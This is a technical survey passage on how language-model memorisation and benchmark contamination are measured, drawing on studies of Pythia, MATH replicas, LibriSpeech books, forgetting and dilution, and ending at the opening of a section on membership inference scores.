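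Their own method replays recorded teacher histories and lets the student act only at the current step, selecting early steps more often than late ones. It doesn't need the live environment while the student trains, and it ran at least four times as fast per attempt. On search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable after the student's actions, it performed about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. It did better on mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student, even though its prefixes were further from those the student would produce in use.

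## Separating memorisation from predictability

A text may have low perplexity because the model trained on it or because the model would have predicted it well anyway. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and then states the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would give those digits a high probability without having trained on them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so memory accounts for less of that speaker's recitation.

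### Completing a text without having trained on it

Even word-for-word reproduction does not prove that a model trained on a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on web text and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. Across the model sizes they tried, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

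The filter had missed near-duplicates of many of these passages. Liu and colleagues found one for every passage they looked up. When they then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model still completed about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% figure overstates predictability because it includes passages whose reworded copies were still in the training data. The stricter filter probably makes the 1% figure too low, since it also removes ordinary phrases from which a model could have learned to predict the passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-2-1B, and software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the passages that model completed.

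In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) looked for predictable passages without retraining a model. They compared the probability of a continuation after its real prefix with its average probability after random prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also fairly likely elsewhere, so its high probability is weak evidence of memorisation. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier criteria would label memorised were also fairly likely after random prefixes. The test misses passages that are predictable only from their own prefix. "501, 502, 503" is rare after a random prefix but obvious after "498, 499, 500", so the test would treat it as memorised.

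### Counterfactual memorisation

To separate memorisation from predictability, one needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. The counterfactual memorisation of a text $x$ is the difference

$$m(x)=\underbrace{\log P_{\text{with }x}(x)}_{\text{observed}}-\underbrace{\log P_{\text{without }x}(x)}_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

where both models come from the same training run except that one run omits $x$. In the invented maple syrup example, the log-likelihood was −0.74 nats with training on the sentence and −4.61 without, so $m$ is 3.87 nats, or 0.97 per token. For an easy text both terms are high and $m$ is near zero.

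In a real training run, we can observe the first term but not the second, just as we cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests based on verbatim completion avoid the problem by assuming that the model could not have completed the text without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage but not for a short or formulaic one.

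### Retraining with and without the text

The most direct way to estimate memorisation is to compare models that trained on a document with models that did not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For every document, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. The difference between the two groups' average accuracy in predicting the document's tokens estimates the effect of training on it.

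Training on a document raised accuracy by less than 4 percentage points for near-identical notices about stock options, but by 65 points for a report printed in capitals. The largest effects were on documents of intermediate difficulty. Models already predicted easy documents well without training on them, and predicted the hardest ones badly even after training on them.

Reusing the same 400 models for every document reduces the compute needed. Tiwari and colleagues instead retrained a separate model for each of 50 passages to check their less compute-intensive test, which had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on random halves of a dataset are enough to give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Researchers can also plant texts deliberately. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In each pair,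 one model was trained on standard data and the other on the same kind of data with inserted passages.

Retraining doesn't fully show how a text affected a particular released model. Each new run may start from different random parameters and process the data in a different order, so averaging over runs measures the text's effect under a training procedure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers often confuse this average with the text's effect on one specific model. The distinction matters because a text may appear near the end of one run and near the beginning of another.

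Morris and colleagues replace the missing model with a reference model and count how many bits better the target model predicts the text:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

Comparing the target model with a reference model needs no retraining if a suitable reference exists, but any difference in general ability between the two models also affects the estimate of memorisation. For real text, the reference was a larger model trained on much more data, including the target's training data. It may have memorised some of the same texts, which would hide part of the target's memorisation.

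### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the parameters of a finished model would change if training had omitted one text. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $N$ for the number of training texts and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the approximation is

$$\theta_{-x}\approx\theta+\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,x)$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $x$ fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Scoring $x$ with the adjusted parameters gives the missing counterfactual term.

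The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), that $H$ is positive definite, and that training has reached the minimum. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically satisfy none of these conditions, so the estimates can be badly biased. The method also cannot be applied to checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), because their parameters are still far from any minimum.

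### Comparing trained texts with held-out texts

A less demanding approach estimates an average across many texts instead of a value for each one. The simple difference uses a single model and subtracts the mean log-likelihood of held-out texts from that of trained texts. It is unbiased if both groups are random samples from the same source. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* met this condition for Wikipedia by randomly assigning documents to the training and test sets. The 2025 study found that giving documents extra weight in training had a small effect compared with the natural variation between datasets. Without random assignment, an ordinary difference in difficulty could easily obscure an effect of that size.

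Researchers who train their own models can also balance difficulty in advance. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) first scored book excerpts with a model trained only on web text. It then divided them into 12 groups of similar perplexity and repeated the groups different numbers of times in training. This is rarely possible with models that other people have trained. Developers may, for example, remove duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set.

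Lesci and colleagues use a method from econometrics, difference-in-differences, that allows the groups to start at different levels. It scores both groups at a checkpoint before the model trains on the texts of interest and again afterwards. The held-out group's change estimates how much the trained group would have improved anyway:

$$\hat m=(\bar Y^{\text{trained}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}})-(\bar Y^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{before}})$$

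Here $\bar Y$ is a group's mean log-likelihood. Suppose the scores, in nats per token, are as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −3.10 | −2.80 | +0.30 |
| Held-out texts | −3.05 | −2.90 | +0.15 |
| Trained minus held-out | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

The simple difference after training is 0.10 nats, but the trained texts were 0.05 nats harder to predict before training. Difference-in-differences corrects for this and gives 0.15 nats. General improvement alone would have brought the trained texts to −2.95, and they reached −2.80.

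The method can also reduce noise. A text that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next, so subtracting its earlier score removes much of the variation in difficulty between texts. If scores have the same variance throughout and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two checkpoints, the variance of the estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the simple difference. The variance falls to a tenth at a correlation of 0.95, but rises if the correlation is below 0.5.

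### Parallel trends and no anticipation

Difference-in-differences does not require identical groups, but it relies on two weaker assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that both groups would have improved by the same amount on average without training on the texts of interest. This fails if the groups contain different kinds of text that the model learns at different speeds. Suppose the trained texts in the table are code and the held-out texts are prose, and over this period the model improves by 0.25 nats on code it has not trained on. Training on the texts then contributed only 0.05 nats, but the method still gives an estimate of 0.15 nats. The second assumption is that the training data contains no copies of the held-out texts. Such copies raise the held-out group's score and make the effect look too small.

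No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This assumption fails when the same text, or a close copy, appeared earlier in training, as happens in a second pass through the data. The "before" score then already includes some memorisation, so the method measures only what the latest repetition added.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that the final version of Pythia-1B could complete verbatim with passages that it could not. The losses of the two groups diverged after about 256 training steps for passages with more than five copies in the data, and after about 1,000 steps for rarer ones. The full run had 143,000 steps, so if the order was random, even a passage with five copies had only about a 3.5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000. For most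 of the rarer memorised passages, the loss had therefore probably begun to diverge before the model trained on them, perhaps because they were more predictable or resembled other texts.

This does not invalidate the method for randomly chosen texts, but it is a good reason not to apply difference-in-differences to passages chosen because someone noticed a model could recite them. Eichin and colleagues selected their passages by whether the finished model had memorised them, which almost guarantees that the groups differ in other ways.

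### What Lesci and colleagues found in Pythia

Pythia is a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints. Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, each about 2,000 tokens long, and computed the log-likelihood of every sequence at 96 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. They treated the training texts from each 1,000-step interval as one group, represented by 100 of the sampled sequences. To limit the problem of repeated text, they used the models trained on deduplicated data and focused on the first pass through it.

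Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The 70-million-parameter model had no measurable memorisation of a text after the first checkpoint following training on it. In larger models, memorisation declined over roughly the next 25,000 steps and then levelled off. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that the results for the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter model well.

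The immediate effect of training on a text was strongest early in the run and followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update and falls over most of training. But by the end of the first pass, the most recent texts had the largest effects, and many earlier groups had no statistically significant effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early updates store a text strongly but also overwrite earlier texts, while small late updates leave recent texts more intact. Their data cannot confirm this explanation, because the learning rate followed a fixed schedule while the rest of the model was also changing. A non-significant result from 100 texts also does not show that no effect remained.

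### Later work on recency

Pythia's developers originally found that a text's position in training did not affect memorisation. Biderman, who led the Pythia project, and colleagues now accept that later texts are more likely to be memorised. They cite Lesci's results and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters gave higher likelihoods to texts from later in its training. An independently trained model of the same size showed almost no such trend on the same texts, which rules out the possibility that the later texts just happened to be easier to predict.

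Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, scored training batches with the finished model and plotted the loss against when each batch appeared in training, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Early batches scored much like unseen text, as the Pythia results would suggest. But the batches with the lowest loss often came before the end of training. In one model, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training, and the model best predicted batches from before the drop. The later updates were too small to store much about new batches or to overwrite much of what the model had already learned.

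For a given learning-rate schedule, the position of the low point depended mainly on

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens per batch, $\eta$ the peak learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) and $D$ the total number of training tokens. A larger $\tau$ means that old updates fade more slowly, and it moves the low point earlier. Recency is therefore a fair description of Pythia but not a general rule, and test texts near the end of a run are not always the ones that inflate a score most.

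### A stricter definition

Ghosh and colleagues object that counterfactual memorisation is too easy to establish. When a model trains on its data many times, its loss on a text outside the data first falls, then rises as the model overfits. Late in training, part of the difference in loss between a model trained with the text and one trained without it therefore comes from the second model getting worse. Their alternative, contextual memorisation, compares the first model's loss with the lowest loss the second reaches at any point in training.

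The objection applies to Zhang and colleagues, whose models made 60 passes over the data and began to overfit around the fifth. Some of the gap between the models that had trained on a document and those that had not must come from the second group getting worse at predicting it. The objection matters less for a large model that sees most of its data once, because its loss on new text is usually still falling when training ends. The ordinary definition is also the right one for correcting a score, since the aim is to find what the same training run would have scored without the text.

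### How memorisation changes an average score

A test set is usually a mixture of texts that the model trained on and texts that it did not. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens belongs to trained texts, and training on them lowered their loss by an average of $\bar m$ nats per token, the observed loss is

$$L_{\text{observed}}=L_{\text{clean}}-f\,\bar m$$

Suppose a model would have had a loss of 3.00 nats per token on a clean test, but 10% of the test was in its training data, which lowered its loss on that part by 0.5 nats per token. Its overall loss falls to 2.95 and its perplexity from 20.1 to 19.1. A competitor that trained on none of the test has a loss of 2.98 and a perplexity of 19.7. The competitor would have ranked first without contamination, but it ranks second. Contamination of just over 4% would have been enough to reverse the order.

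A comparison between two models can still be biased when both are equally contaminated. If the same 10% of the test was in both training sets, but a larger model gained 0.5 nats on it and a smaller one gained 0.3, contamination gives the larger model an advantage of 0.02 nats averaged over the whole test. The Pythia results suggest that this bias would usually favour larger models.

The gap in loss between test texts the model trained on and those it didn't is not a reliable estimate of $\bar m$ either, because texts that people copy widely across the web may also be easier than average. Suppose the contaminated tenth of the test set would have had a loss of 2.70 without contamination, and the rest has a loss of 3.03. Contamination lowers the tenth's loss to 2.20, so the overall loss is again 2.95. The gap is now 0.83 nats, of which only 0.50 is memorisation. Deleting the contaminated texts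 would raise the model's loss to 3.03, not to its clean value of 3.00, because the remaining texts are harder on average. The new score is still useful for ranking models if all of them are scored on the same remaining texts and none trained on those texts.

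## How repetition, model size and later training change the effect

Contamination can leave no detectable trace or let a model recite an entire test set, depending on how many copies of the test text the training data contains, how large the model is and what it trains on afterwards. Researchers have studied these factors by deliberately contaminating training data.

### A mathematics test copied up to 3,162 times

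In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. They mixed in between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, so each copy displaced about 1.4 million tokens of web text.

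With up to 10 replicas, the models solved about as few problems as uncontaminated models did. At around 100 replicas, accuracy under greedy decoding jumped to nearly 100%. The loss on the reference solutions was far more sensitive and fell with a single replica.

Larger models gained more from any given number of test-set replicas, even though the replicas made up a smaller share of their training data. At 316 replicas, the test set made up about 65% of the smallest model's training data but only 6% of the largest model's.

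Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the models had learned any mathematics by rewording the problems while keeping the numbers, or changing the numbers while keeping the wording. Accuracy on both versions was at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000. The contaminated models had memorised particular strings of text. But models this small can't solve competition problems without contamination, so the experiment does not show how memorisation would combine with real ability in a large model.

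### What "below the irreducible error" means

For each number of replicas, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the test losses of the different model sizes:

$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and $K$ and $\gamma$ describe how the loss falls as compute grows. $E$, the irreducible error, is the loss that the curve would approach with unlimited compute. The fitted $E$ was 3.594 nats per token without replicas and 0.0347 with 316 replicas, which correspond to perplexities of 36 and 1.04.

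Solving the equation for $C$ shows that a clean model would need $(K/(L-E))^{1/\gamma}$ compute to reach a loss of $L$. This grows without limit as $L$ approaches $E$, and no amount of compute is enough to get below $E$. Almost every model that trained on even one replica had a loss below 3.594, which by this equation is lower than a clean model could reach with any amount of compute.

The irreducible error of the clean models limits how well they can predict text they have not trained on. But a model that has stored a text doesn't need to work out what comes next, so its loss on that text can approach zero.

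The value of 3.594 is much less certain than the measured losses, because it comes from fitting a curve with three parameters to five models and extrapolating from a hundredfold range of compute to infinite compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to six models of the same family and similar sizes, and warns that six points are barely enough to determine its parameters. The value also corresponds to a perplexity of 36, which seems high for mathematical solutions, since they repeat much of the notation in the problem. A larger model that learned mathematics from clean text might well do better, and a curve fitted to models that cannot do mathematics would not predict this. It is more certain that one replica lowered the loss by more than the small-model trend predicts for any increase in compute.

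The floor of 0.0347 is an extrapolation too. Larger models train on more web text, so 316 replicas make up a smaller share of their data, and the trend may not continue. Schaeffer and colleagues also say their result may conflict with Hayes and colleagues' weak results in detecting individual training texts. However, an average over 5,000 problems can reveal a shift too small to recognise in any one problem.

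### Why memorised solutions fail under sampling

A model can have a very low loss on a solution and still rarely reproduce it. Accuracy in the MATH experiment held steady up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models with 10 replicas or fewer, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 replicas, the same change lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

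The chain rule explains most of this. Suppose a model's surprisal is 0.01 nats at every token of a memorised solution, which is a perplexity of 1.01. The probability of sampling the whole solution is $e^{-0.01T}$ for $T$ tokens, or 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. Greedy decoding would reproduce all 400 tokens if the memorised token is always the most probable one.

Under teacher forcing, one poor prediction adds little to the loss, but in free sampling the first wrong token can end the recitation. The teacher-forced probabilities already predict how often that first error will happen, so exposure bias isn't needed to explain it. Exposure bias matters once the model has to continue from an unfamiliar prefix. A model that could do the mathematics might still reach the answer another way, but these models could not.

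In practice, surprisal changes along a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average surprisal at position $t$ usually followed the first formula below, which leads to the second for the probability of sampling a whole solution of $T$ tokens:

$$s_t\approx s_\infty+A\,t^{-\beta},\qquad P(T)\approx\exp\!\left(-s_\infty(T-1)-\frac{A}{1-\beta}\left(T^{1-\beta}-1\right)\right)$$

They distinguish three regimes, illustrated here with invented values:

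| Regime | Values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay: surprisal levels off above zero | $s_\infty=0.01$, $A=0$ | 37% | 1.8% | 0.00001% |
| Brittle memorisation: surprisal falls slowly towards zero | $s_\infty=0$, $A=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$ | 17% | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| Lock-in: surprisal falls quickly towards zero | $s_\infty=0$, $A=0.1$, $\beta=1.5$ | 84% | 83% | 82% |

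In the lock-in regime, the model becomes certain so quickly that almost all the risk is in the first few tokens. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ changes the exponent to roughly $\beta/\tau$, so a higher temperature can move a model from lock-in to brittle memorisation.

The formula is less reliable for long solutions. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach token 800, so the average there comes from a small and unusual group. In the largest and most contaminated models, surprisal rose at these late positions instead of continuing to fall.

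### One copy of each book

Accidental contamination usually involves far fewer than hundreds of copies. The overlap between LibriSpeech and the Pile, which affected nearly two-thirds of the evaluation utterances, is more typical. Tseng and colleagues found a similar overlap for Common Voice, another speech recognition dataset, where almost a third of the English evaluation sentences (10,388 of 32,796) appeared word for word in the Pile's Wikipedia articles.

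The Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, had slightly lower perplexity on LibriSpeech sentences from books in the Pile than on the other LibriSpeech sentences. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it using counts from a corpus. The corpus contained none of the evaluation sentences, yet the n-gram models also predicted the sentences from the Pile's books better. The gap in Pythia may therefore reflect ordinary differences in difficulty. Difference-in-differences addresses this problem when suitable checkpoints exist.

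This is why their main comparison used pairs of models trained with and without 82 books that were missing from the Pile. The 2.5-point drop in perplexity described earlier came from one such pair. Training on the books also lowered perplexity on test sentences from those books in every other pair, and the effect was largest in the biggest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, including each book twice lowered perplexity by 4.7 points. Adding 82 unrelated books from LibriSpeech's training set lowered it by only 0.6 points, so a greater share of books in the data explains little of the effect.

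However, the unrelated books have different characters and settings, so some of the improvement may come from learning a particular novel's names and vocabulary rather than from memorising the test sentences. Both give the contaminated model an unfair advantage in a test of how well it predicts new books.

The contaminated models often predicted the other LibriSpeech sentences slightly worse. Tseng and colleagues interpret this as harm to performance on unseen text, but the evidence is mixed, since the model that trained on each book twice predicted those sentences slightly better. These sentences also came from books in the Pile, so both models in a pair may have trained on some of them.

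Chudnovsky and colleagues provide stronger evidence that repetition can worsen predictions on other text. They gave 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied the number of distinct documents, and so the number of copies of each. Loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of copies, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the damage peaked at about 155 copies and was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Accidental contamination rarely takes up 10% of a corpus, but when repetition is this heavy, comparing contaminated and clean texts within one model overstates memorisation because the loss on the clean texts has also risen.

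### Speech recognition errors barely changed

Tseng and colleagues also built speech recognisers from their language models by training a small network to connect each one to a speech encoder. With the contaminated 6.9-billion-parameter model, perplexity on the contaminated sentences fell slightly, from 1.610 to 1.603 on one evaluation set.

Error rates showed no consistent pattern. When the recognisers produced plain lower-case text, the word error rate on contaminated sentences fell from 3.94% to 3.50% on one test set and rose from 6.85% to 6.97% on another. One of the largest improvements, from 3.28% to 2.77%, was on sentences that did not come from the added books. The recording already determines most of the words, as the low perplexities show. A small increase in a sentence's probability rarely changes which candidate ranks first, so contamination can distort a likelihood measurement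 without noticeably changing recognition accuracy.

### Model size and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured contamination in multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. They mixed questions from seven tests, kept 10,000 out of the training data and inserted others at random positions up to 144 times. They also filtered out near-duplicates, which could have skewed the comparison between questions the model had trained on and those it hadn't. To check the filtering, they compared a clean model with a heavily contaminated one that scored over 97% on its training questions. On the held-out questions, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean model 41.9%.

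The table gives their accuracies for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in a study of how best to divide compute between parameters and data.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
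| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Larger models need fewer copies to gain the same advantage. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. Training on more fresh text reduced the advantage. In the smallest model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the optimal amount.

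To study forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of training data, the model had no accuracy advantage even on questions that had been inserted 144 times. Forgetting was incomplete when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

They also inserted four copies of each question from four tests into the training data of OLMo-7B, a model whose data and checkpoints are public. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on two of the tests.

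In these results, forgetting means losing an advantage in accuracy, so a smaller advantage in likelihood could remain. *Hubble* inserted texts into the training data at random and found that an 8-billion-parameter model had measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times. The model's ability to recite such passages differed measurably only when they appeared at least 16 times.

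Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay. With learning rate $\eta_i$ at step $i$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the share of an update at step $t_1$ that remains directly in the parameters at step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

Bergsma and colleagues expressed the same decay time as a fraction of the whole run, $\tau$, and used it to predict which training batches a model remembers best. When Bordt and colleagues raised the weight decay, models forgot faster, and they always forgot faster than $w$ decayed. From $w$, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate is rough because early updates also influence later ones.

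### The disagreement over dilution

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data dilutes contamination. When they trained some models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount, the extra text lowered the MATH loss of models with few replicas but raised it in models with many. The effect reversed at about 32 replicas for the 34-million-parameter model and at only one for the 93-million-parameter model. Tseng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the perplexity advantage stayed roughly the same when they increased the data from 15 billion to 60 billion tokens.

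| | Contaminating text | Parameters | Data, in Chinchilla amounts | Main measure | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | Whole books, once | 1.4–6.9 billion | At most about 2 | Perplexity per word | About constant |
| Bordt and colleagues | Single questions, 4–144 times | 124 million | 2–15 | Accuracy | Weaker |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Whole test set, up to 3,162 times | 34–344 million | 1–16 | Loss | Weaker |
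| *Hubble* | Short texts, 1–256 times | 8 billion | About 0.7 and 3.7 | Loss and accuracy | Weaker |

Training length is an obvious possible explanation. Even for the smallest model in the LibriSpeech experiment, 60 billion tokens is only about twice the Chinchilla amount. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies still raised accuracy by 18 points at that multiple. But *Hubble* found dilution over a range that was not much longer, so training length is probably not the whole explanation.

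The choice between perplexity and log-likelihood as the unit of measurement cannot explain the disagreement. Longer training lowers perplexity, so a constant gap in perplexity corresponds to a growing gap in log-likelihood. A 2.5-point drop in perplexity is 0.020 nats per word at a perplexity of 126, but 0.025 at a perplexity of 100.

Noise may matter more. One copy of each book had a small effect, and the LibriSpeech experiment calculated its confidence intervals by resampling sentences, not by repeating the training, so random differences between runs could hide some dilution. The contaminating text also differed. A novel mentions its characters thousands of times, and a model may retain knowledge of them longer than the wording of an isolated question. No one has yet tested this by inserting whole books and single sentences in the same experiment.

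Most of the evidence supports dilution, especially for models trained far beyond the Chinchilla amount, as many recent ones are. But the LibriSpeech result is a reason not to assume that a larger corpus always removes the effect of a single copy.

### Dose and timing

*The Contamination Paradox* (2025), an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others, explains dilution in terms of dose, the share of training tokens that come from the test. A model memorises the test if it has enough parameters and if memorising would reduce its overall training loss enough. Adding fresh text lowers the dose, so memorising the test reduces the overall loss by less. This would explain why the same number of copies can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

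The effect depends on when copies appear in training as well as how many there are. *Hubble* trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same inserted texts at different stages. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no memorisation in the final model, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left more than texts spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect for questions whose copies happened to be evenly spaced, followed by those whose copies were concentrated near the end. The results may differ because *Hubble* confined all copies to one quarter, while Bordt's team placed copies at random and grouped the questions afterwards by where their copies fell. Both found that early copies mattered least.

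### Fine-tuning after contamination

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 replicas, made no difference at 10 and raised the loss of models with more.

The loss on the contaminated test rose because the models were forgetting the memorised problems, even as they learned to predict new ones. On problems with changed numbers, which were new to every model, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by up to 2.8 nats. A developer who looked only at the contaminated test would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had made the models worse at mathematical text.

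### Reworded and translated copies

The experiments above mostly used exact copies, which developers can find and remove more easily than reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for texts similar in meaning to test problems and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found equivalents of more than three-quarters of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, although they searched all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the main training data.

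They also found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles in the data for the last stage of fine-tuning, during which the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, with no copies in the data, so contamination can explain at most the later gain.

Whether a model benefits from a reworded copy depends on the model and how it is trained. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on translations of English tests into seven languages, then tested them on the English originals.

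| Test | Scores without contamination | Change after training on translations |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60–64% | +1 to +17 points |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 39–42% | +38 to +53 points |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 61–64% | −15 to +20 points |

The gains in mathematics may be large partly because numbers look the same in every language. Yao and colleagues deliberately trained the models until they had memorised the translations, so the results show what is possible rather than what a few stray translations would do. Bordt's team also cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a 13-billion-parameter model gained more than 20 points after training on reworded questions.

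*Hubble* found no such benefit when researchers scattered reworded MMLU questions through the main training data, and the models still failed the original questions. Reworded biographies had a much stronger effect: an 8-billion-parameter model could often supply personal details when given only a name. Every version of a biography states the same facts, so the model has many chances to connect them with the name, whereas a test question may be the only text that connects its particular details with the answer.

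Even a change of format can prevent transfer. *Hubble* added WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, to the training data as multiple-choice questions. When the models had to fill in a blank instead, their accuracy on the contaminated examples fell as the number of copies rose.

Fine-tuning seems to produce broader gains. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded versions of half of a test's problems. On some tests, accuracy rose by about 20% on both the trained half and the held-out half. The training examples included reasoning written by a stronger model, which may have taught Olmo 3 how to approach that type of problem. Related tests showed little improvement, so the gain did not reflect a general increase in reasoning ability. In such a case, comparing the two halves would show no difference, even though contamination had inflated the scores on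 both.

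## Inferring whether one text was in the training data

In those experiments, researchers put a text into the training data and measured how the loss changed. Membership inference is the reverse problem of deciding, from a finished model's predictions, whether a given text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

A membership test scores a text and flags it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call these tests attacks because they first studied them as threats to privacy. For example, if a model was trained only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record is a member learns that person's diagnosis. More recent work uses the same tests to look for copyrighted books and benchmark questions in training data.

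Papers usually summarize a test's performance by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC covers all thresholds, but accusing a company of using a particular book requires a strict one. Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate (the share of members that the test flags) at a fixed false positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags by mistake).

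### From raw loss to Min-K%++

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text with the sign reversed, $-L(x)$, so a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. However, a text can also score high without having been in the training data if it is easy to predict. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes the main alternatives, each of which corrects for part of this problem.

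One subtracts the loss from that of a reference model:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x)=L_{\text{ref}}(x)-L(x)$$

Comparing the text's likelihood under the target model and a reference model removes the predictability that the two models share. As with memorisation estimates that use a reference model, the result is less reliable if the two models differ in general ability or if the reference model also trained on the text.

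Another score needs no second language model. It divides the loss by $z(x)$, the size of the text after compression with the ordinary program zlib:

$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x)=-\frac{L(x)}{z(x)}$$

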